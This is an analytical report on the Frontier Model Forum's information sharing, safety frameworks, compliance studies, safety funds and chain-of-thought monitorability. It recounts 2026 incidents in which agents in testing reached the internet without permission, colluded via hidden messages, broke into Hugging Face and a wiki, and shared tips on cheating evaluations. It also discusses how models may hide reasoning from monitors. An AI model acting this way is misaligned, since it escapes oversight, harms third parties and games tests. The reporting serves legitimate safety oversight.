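Using the channel in this way may complicate the FMF's plans to expand. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation attacks, so it is unlikely to join a channel that they use to look for copying. The legal position is also unsettled, because companies that act together against a competitor raise antitrust questions. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. Others have gone further and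 proposed an antitrust exemption.

### How the channel compares with cybersecurity's sharing centres

The nearest model for the FMF's channel is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which serves a particular industry, such as banking or energy. A member that suffers or spots an attack can tell the centre, whose analysts assess the information and pass it on to other members. Like the FMF, ISACs depend heavily on trust.

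Members of a banking ISAC mostly warn each other about criminals and about flaws in software they bought from others. Sharing is much more awkward for FMF members, who often have to reveal flaws in their own products to companies selling close substitutes. Anonymity is also harder to arrange among six companies, since a jailbreak written for a particular model may reveal who sent it.

One advantage of the small group is that a company that takes warnings but never sends any should stand out among six companies whose staff meet regularly, whereas it may go unnoticed in a centre with hundreds of members. The other companies can then respond by sharing less with it.

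The evidence, though old, suggests that companies make little use of these centres. In the 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited, few respondents notified their industry's centre after an incident. The survey did not count warnings sent before an incident, so it may understate how much companies shared. Still, it shows that companies can leave a working channel mostly unused, which is why the FMF's missing figures matter.

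President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a separate centre for AI, the AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with two other federal offices. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that talks were continuing and that Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, did not know when the centre would be finished. Cybersecurity Dive quoted him as wanting "to get that relationship right".

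In June, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new" ones, because trusted relationships take time to build. He described the FMF's arrangement as a voluntary side agreement that complements the ISACs. His point about trust is sound, but relying on existing channels also benefits their current members. A public centre could admit developers that don't qualify for the FMF or don't want to join it, along with the operators of power grids and hospitals that an attacker might target.

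In July 2026, the White House announced a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group therefore mainly covers flaws in other people's software, while the FMF's channel covers flaws and dangerous abilities in the AI models themselves. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), published the same month, argues for a different design, an AI threat fusion centre. In US security policy, a fusion centre is usually a government-backed office where analysts combine intelligence from several organisations.

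### The agent incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI had two incidents that other developers would have wanted to know about. Some of its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and others took over a little-used German wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating in their evaluations. Both incidents seem to fall within the FMF agreement, which names hacking ability and model autonomy as capabilities of concern.

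The dates below for the Hugging Face incident come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, compiled the dates of the wiki takeover.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 24 May to 22 June | Agents post on the German wiki, making about 13,000 edits in a single week | A wiki moderator saw the posts; what OpenAI knew is unclear |
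| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI finds that its internal software service has an intruder | OpenAI's security staff, then JFrog, which makes the software |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it | The public |
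| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 4 and 5 September | Outside researchers reveal the wiki takeover, and OpenAI acknowledges it | The public |

It is unknown whether OpenAI told other FMF members about either incident before the public learned of it.

OpenAI had little time to do so in the case of the Hugging Face break-in. It realised only on 20 July, and partly by accident, that the two companies were investigating the same event. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI made the connection after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials it had come across, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. By then Hugging Face had gone to the police, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of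 Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, wrote that the FBI had heard about the intrusion well before OpenAI noticed its own part in it.

The earlier warning signs are a better test of the channel. By 6 July, OpenAI staff had seen agents exchange messages they were not supposed to, reach the internet without permission, and take control of an internal service. Less than two months before, the FMF had assigned this kind of precursor event to voluntary sharing. Other developers run similar tests and could have checked their own environments.

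OpenAI warned JFrog on 6 July about the flaw in JFrog's software. Security teams have well-established practices for telling a supplier about a flaw in its product, but AI developers have no equally settled way to tell each other that their agents have started to evade controls and work together.

The information also seems not to have reached the right people within OpenAI. A team saw the agents' message board in late May, but its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Even with an agreement to share warnings, companies can't pass one on until it reaches the people who could send it.

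An early warning might have helped other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Three of the FMF's six members therefore had much the same problem. A warning might have come too late to prevent the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but it could still have helped the companies find them sooner.

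Companies outside the FMF had to ask for details in public. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted such requests three days after OpenAI's announcement, including one from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at the AI start-up Thinking Machines. None of the people quoted worked for another FMF member. Members may have already received a private account, or they may only have preferred not to criticise OpenAI openly. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Every developer could read both, inside or outside the FMF.

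OpenAI had much more time to warn its peers about the wiki. The agents' activity there stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down. If he is right, someone at the company knew about the takeover more than ten weeks before outside researchers made it public. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. In its public statement, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when, according to Fortune (2026).

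OpenAI said in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. This is a somewhat convincing reason for not telling the public, but a weaker one for any silence towards other developers, since OpenAI had signed the FMF agreement to share such information with them privately more than a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour within weeks. The framework could also set a deadline for warning other developers, which the published terms of the FMF agreement lack.

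## Best-practice documents, and whether developers follow them

The FMF uses a private channel for warnings about particular attacks and flaws, while its best-practice documents cover routine safety work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The documents are not binding, so they make the public safer only if developers choose to follow them.

### How the FMF writes its guidance

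According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the group working on safety frameworks draws on academics, government and members' own specialists, and its documents go through "careful review" before publication. The FMF then invites comments from readers.

In its finished reports, the FMF describes a common practice when members do much the same thing, and lists the options or sets out each company's policy side by side when they differ. No member has to give way, which makes agreement easier but weakens the guidance.

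Some material stays among members. They used the information-sharing channel to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, for example, but the Frontier Model Forum's public list of publications has no document on that subject. At the end of July 2026, the list contained these 18 issue briefs:

| Subject | Issue briefs |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | *Components of Safety Frameworks* (November 2024); *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) |
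| Testing and monitoring | *What is Red Teaming?* (October 2023); *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024); a taxonomy of pre-deployment evaluations (December 2024); *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026); multilingual evaluations (July 2026) |
| Biology | A taxonomy of biosafety evaluations (December 2024); reporting tiers for their results (March 2025); *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025); a taxonomy of safeguards against misuse (July 2025); AI agents and biological tools (July 2026) |
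| Security | *Foundational Security Practices* (July 2024); *AI for Cyber Defense* (November 2024); *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026); *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) |
| Other | *Measuring Training Compute* (May 2024); information sharing and incident reporting (May 2026) |

In April 2025, the FMF began a series of longer technical reports on frontier safety frameworks with *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which covers how to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. The FMF added *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* and *Frontier Mitigations* in June, a report on outside testing in August, and one on advanced cyber risks in February 2026.

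The series' mitigations report covers safeguards in models and the systems around them, but not organisational security, risk governance or safety culture. In the capability report, the Frontier Model Forum offers a "field-wide perspective" instead of describing any one company's methods. This helps newcomers learn the methods, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a particular member uses them.

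### The guidance on outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) discusses when developers should let outsiders check their safety work and describes three uses for such checks.

- **Confirmation.** Outsiders check the developer's own work. They can repeat its tests, judge whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the whole argument that leads from the results to a decision to release the model.
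- **Robustness.** Outsiders test the model with methods of their own choosing, or attack its safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders provide skills that the developer lacks, such as expertise in biosecurity.

Much of the advice is practical. Assessors who can't repeat every test should repeat those whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at AI research, assessors should rerun the tests behind that claim. Reviewers should also ask whether a hacking exercise tests real attack skills or only puzzle-solving, and whether a biology exam measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. They should look out for circular arguments, and for developers who treat a failure to find a danger as proof that it doesn't exist.

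The FMF also acknowledges the limits of each method. To repeat a test properly, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts, which are often hard to get. Even then, the model may answer differently the second time. A review of documents shows how a company designed its safeguards, but not how well they withstand attack. The FMF adds that safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful abilities accessible.

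It is much less firm about when any of this should happen. Developers should use outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and in the depth most likely to produce useful results. Assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. For tests with independently chosen methods, the assessors may be the company's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. The FMF describes all this as current and emerging practice "rather than prescribed standards", and says its members often differ in why and how they use outside assessors.

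It leaves large questions for later, including how to standardise methods, how much access assessors should get, who should pay them, and how to share findings without exposing commercial secrets. The FMF also planned a follow-up that would relate its three categories to established terms in testing and accreditation, but a year later its list of publications did not include one.

As a result, it is hard to say what would violate this guidance. A company that never hired an outside assessor could say that the circumstances weren't appropriate, and one that hired an assessor but kept the findings secret would also comply.

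The FMF had a fair reason for caution in August 2025, because few organisations could do outside testing well and strict rules might have locked in poor tests. But it says such testing is particularly valuable for models near or past a dangerous capability threshold, and it could have set a narrow minimum by recommending that every such model get an outside assessment before release.

### Where members disagree about acceptable risk

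Frontier safety frameworks usually have two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company uses a second threshold to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

To judge what is "enough", a company needs something to compare the risk with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023, which is clear and consistent but puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other models and tools already make possible.

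The Frontier Model Forum warns that marginal comparisons can lead to "risk creep". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model raises the overall risk by 5 per cent and companies accept any increase below 10 per cent. Every model would be accepted, but after ten models the risk would be 63 per cent higher.

Members had not settled on a common baseline when the FMF compared their frameworks in June 2025:

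| Company | How it took other developers' models into account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable system without comparable ones. It had to confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. |
| Google | Its use of its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. |
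| Anthropic | It used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment. It could reconsider its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, but it had to stay more cautious than that developer and press for regulation. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Meta | It asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible. |
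| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools. |

This is the most informative part of the series because the FMF names each company and quotes its policy. It shows that all six companies took some account of what others had released, and three had explicitly linked their safeguards to those of their competitors.

### How frontier safety frameworks spread

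The research group METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In it, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework within a few months, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

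In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. They agreed to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, frameworks explaining how they would assess and respond to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded that only three companies had detailed policies at the time. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025.

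By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). So at least eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework that METR counted. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI), both among the original sixteen, still had no full framework in the summer of 2026.

METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies. The table splits METR's counts between the FMF's six members and the six other companies (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia).

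| Element | FMF members (of 6) | Others (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards on released models | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 |
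| Plans for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |

The members' policies contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, compared with 36 for the others. METR recorded only whether each element was present, and some are easy to include. A company can meet the accountability test by saying it intends to set up oversight, while a real condition for halting development could cost it a lot of money.

Policies that share an element may still apply it differently. In biology, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level requires meaningful help to someone of medium skill with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one. Its "Critical" level covers cases such as a model that makes a known threat much easier for people with little skill. Companies have adopted a common structure and vocabulary,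 but the same model could trigger stricter safeguards at one company and not at another.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's early policies implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, but they always included an exception. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed that the promise to pause was firm, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

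On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It moved stronger protection against hostile states stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to its recommendations for the industry.

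Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that US politics had turned against regulation, and the third was that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, the company also cited "heightened competition".

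Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence.

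Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the overall risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it, because they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself, since the policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow the company closely judged it more harshly and thought it had broken its commitments.

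The argument from honesty is reasonable, but it doesn't show that voluntary promises can be relied on in general. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing its own.

### What other companies did next

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its policy in its next revision, in April 2026. It introduced earlier thresholds for significant but not yet severe harm, and raised its security standard to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals. GovAI staff welcomed both changes in a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but criticised the thin section on governance, which doesn't identify who can block a release. Google DeepMind also promised to involve outsiders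 only "as needed", and did not copy Anthropic's Risk Reports.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic had also written a separate compliance document. The GovAI review described this separation as unnecessary and welcomed the fact that Google DeepMind had not done the same.

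In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. It is hard to know how much Anthropic's decision influenced the others, since they faced the same competition and political climate.

In November, Anthropic nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it. Williams and Freund had doubted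 that the company would ever have paused under the old policy, so a framework's wording seems to be a poor guide to what the developer will do.

### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

The most detailed study covers the White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

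The scores are based only on evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Excellent work done in private scored zero, so the scores may not reflect whether companies kept their promises.

The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent, but it doesn't fit the company scores they report.) It is understandable that companies withhold some details, because publishing every security measure would help thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators in this area, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

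The results on information sharing show that a company can easily meet a vague promise. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum because they all belonged to a large consortium run by a US government institute. Nine received credit for sharing information with other companies, seven for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, for sharing non-public information with government.

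The six FMF members took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. One indicator gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and FMF membership was the main way to earn it. But each indicator is worth only about 3 percentage points, so this explains little of the gap.

Differences between the companies probably explain more. The commitments suit large developers of general-purpose models, and several of the non-members, such as Adobe and Salesforce, have other main businesses. Inflection is the only company that signed in July 2023 and never joined the FMF. It scored 37 per cent, but it had lost most of its staff by then.

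Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since making these commitments, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks for AI-generated content and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. These findings roughly match the later scores, although both depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

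The check on the Seoul commitments is cruder. METR recorded which companies published a framework and which elements it contained, but not whether anyone ran the tests or applied the safeguards. GovAI's reviews of Anthropic and Google DeepMind examine the wording more closely, but they also assess documents rather than what the companies did.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 covers more than documents, but its overall grades combine expert judgements on many subjects, so they can't show whether a company followed any particular piece of guidance. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the index's six areas, but that the reviewers also criticised the company for "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports the institute's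 conclusion that the industry was failing to address existential threats.

Most direct evidence of whether developers follow their policies comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

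Anthropic then changed some of the rules it had failed to follow. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it also narrowed that standard to exclude a wider group of insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that can rewrite its own standards can comply with them without becoming safer.

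Frameworks do sometimes lead to visible action, though in both of the following examples the company judged itself against criteria it had set. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest cyber threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the warning within a day of reaching that conclusion. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met a goal for automated red-teaming almost three months early.

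### What caused the spread

The Frontier Model Forum says in its annual report that it played "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. The dates only partly support this claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the FMF issued its first brief on the subject in November 2024. The FMF already existed when these were published, so its members may have discussed the idea privately, but its written guidance came too late to have prompted the first three frameworks.

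Imitation better explains those. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards, and it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies soon afterwards. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's for biological weapons content. METR deserves part of the credit, because it was promoting the same idea. Its *Published company policies* offers draft frameworks and help to developers that want to write their own.

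For the next group, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the public promise in Seoul probably mattered most. They had signed a document with a deadline, and they met it. FMF guidance may well have influenced what they wrote, since the brief on the components of a framework appeared three months earlier, but they would almost certainly have published something without it.

Law has since become the clearest influence. OpenAI gave legal requirements as the reason for its new framework in May 2026, and Anthropic wrote its compliance document to meet similar duties. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU borrowed the idea of a published framework from the voluntary policies. Voluntary guidance may therefore have its largest effect when a legislature makes part of it compulsory.

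The close match between members' policies and FMF guidance is weak evidence that the guidance worked. The FMF describes what its members already do, so their policies would match its reports even if the reports had no influence. Changes among non-members would be more convincing. In December 2025, only one of the six other companies had a policy that covered tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. A good report could teach companies how to run these tests, so that number should rise if FMF guidance is spreading. Evidence that a company changed how it tests its models after reading a report would be stronger still.

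### Whether agreement settles at the weakest member's level

Every FMF member has a seat on its board, so the FMF is unlikely to publish a recommendation that one of them strongly opposes. As one would expect, the report on outside testing accommodates both a company that gives assessors a great deal of access and one that rarely uses assessors.

But members can still do more than a weak joint document recommends. Google DeepMind's tighter security and Anthropic's Risk Reports both go beyond any common minimum. Although the FMF's written guidance may settle near what its least willing member will accept, members' own policies have continued to differ.

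The clauses on competitors are a more serious problem. Suppose three companies each have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth developer releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3. A company that promises only to stay more protective than that developer could drop to 4. OpenAI's extra conditions make such a drop harder, but the developer with the weakest safeguards can still influence the standard at the other three.

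That developer need not belong to the FMF. Since Microsoft and Meta compare a new model with what already exists, a careless release by a non-member could make their next models look less risky. The FMF suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that baseline is. This would keep any one company from falling below the others, but the whole industry could still lower its standards.

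Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic promises in its new policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the costs are comparable. If several developers made the same promise, one company's improvement could raise standards at the others. But they would need to know what each company's safeguards achieve and cost, and FMF reports often describe a practice without naming the company that uses it.

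## Joint research and pooled funding

Frontier developers also study safety problems together. They pay into common funds for outside researchers, their employees write papers with people at rival companies, and they release testing tools for others to use. A common fund suits research whose benefits spread well beyond the company that pays for it, because no single company has much reason to fund that research alone.

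### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, created in October 2023, gives grants to independent researchers. Its donors are the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer.

An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached to develop new ways of testing models' capabilities and risks. The fund would pay only for research on models already deployed, which leaves out models still in private testing, where a new danger is likely to appear first.

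For its second round, the fund held an open call in late 2024 for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It received more than 100 and chose 11. The grants totaled more than $5 million and averaged about $450,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed the recipients in December 2025, 11 months after the call closed. That is slow for a field where a model can be out of date within a year, though some grantees may have received their money before the announcement.

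Four of the projects deal with biology. The California Institute of Technology, for example, is working on ways to detect engineered proteins that imitate dangerous ones, and Faculty AI is automating attacks on models' biological safeguards. In cybersecurity, Morgan State University is comparing how well people work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own goals. None of the 11 titles mentions synthetic content.

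The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF took over the fund. This removed a useful separation between the companies and the grants, because the fund no longer has an outside administrator and the FMF answers to a board made up of those companies and two others. The FMF did not identify who made the final choice of the 11 projects. Those grants used more than $5 million of a fund that the FMF puts at over $10 million, and the first round also has to come out of that sum. The FMF plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

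Besides SecureBio's virology test, the fund has produced a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, written by the research company Nemesys Insights and described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The prompts follow the steps of a biological attack, so a developer can see at which step its model would help an attacker most. In June 2025, the prompts were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

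The same update announced a laboratory study that the FMF is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices attempt a multi-step procedure in a laboratory equipped for moderately dangerous organisms. One group can use a leading AI model and the other has only the internet, so the difference in their success rates would show how much the model helps. This is better evidence than an exam, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through it. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts decides whether and when to release the results.

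### A fund that a government runs

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It began with over £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the total passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

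| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $10 million | Over £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Developers that pay | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Who runs it | The FMF, since 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Latest announced round | 11 projects | 60 projects |
| Main subject | Tests of dangerous abilities | Making AI behave as intended |

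Researchers can get up to £1 million each, along with computing power and mentoring. The computing power matters because academics often can't afford to run experiments on large models.

Both funds are small. Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, expected to give away $19.86 million in a single round in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). That is more than the AI Safety Fund has received in total from all its donors, including four of the richest AI developers. The fund can pay for a good test or a careful trial, but it can't replace developers' own research.

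### A joint paper on reading models' reasoning

Researchers at rival companies can also agree publicly on what their employers should do. The clearest example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). Of its 41 authors, 24 worked at five of the FMF's six members: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The others included staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

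A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs of trouble. Models that cheat or sabotage a task have sometimes written this plainly in their chain of thought, for example "Let's hack".

The paper gave two reasons why this works. First, nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. To reason for longer than those layers allow, a transformer has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, so some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks must appear in the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this is only a habit.

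Google DeepMind researchers had tested the first argument in a separate paper, published about a week before the joint one. They found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*).

Korbak and colleagues agreed that the method was imperfect and could easily be lost. A company might train a model so heavily on getting right answers that its reasoning drifts away from readable English. Penalising suspicious-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions instead of changing them. A company might also adopt a new design in which the model reasons in its internal numbers and writes little or nothing down.

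They asked developers to do three things:

- develop good tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and converge on standard ones;
- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models;
- take monitorability into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The third request was mild. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or it might accept a small fall in return for much better behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warned that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods. The mild request made the paper easier for rivals to sign, but it also let a company release a less monitorable model without clearly going against the paper.

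### What the companies had done by late 2026

OpenAI did the most to meet the first request. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a large set of tests and a score that multiplies the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad behaviour and clears 80 per cent of innocent behaviour scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent behaviour.

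OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. OpenAI ran the tests on three outside models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, that reveal their full reasoning.

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, supports monitoring as one layer of defence but says it is "not a silver bullet", because it works best against harms that require complex reasoning.

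Companies have largely met the second request, though each in its own way. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning, which OpenAI had been the first to include in a standard model release, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their disclosures were only partial on four other points:

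- whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design;
- whether people can read the reasoning;
- whether it matches what the model actually computed;
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.

The three companies also use different tests and definitions, so readers can't reliably tell whose model is easiest to monitor. The first request included a common method, but the companies have not yet agreed on one.

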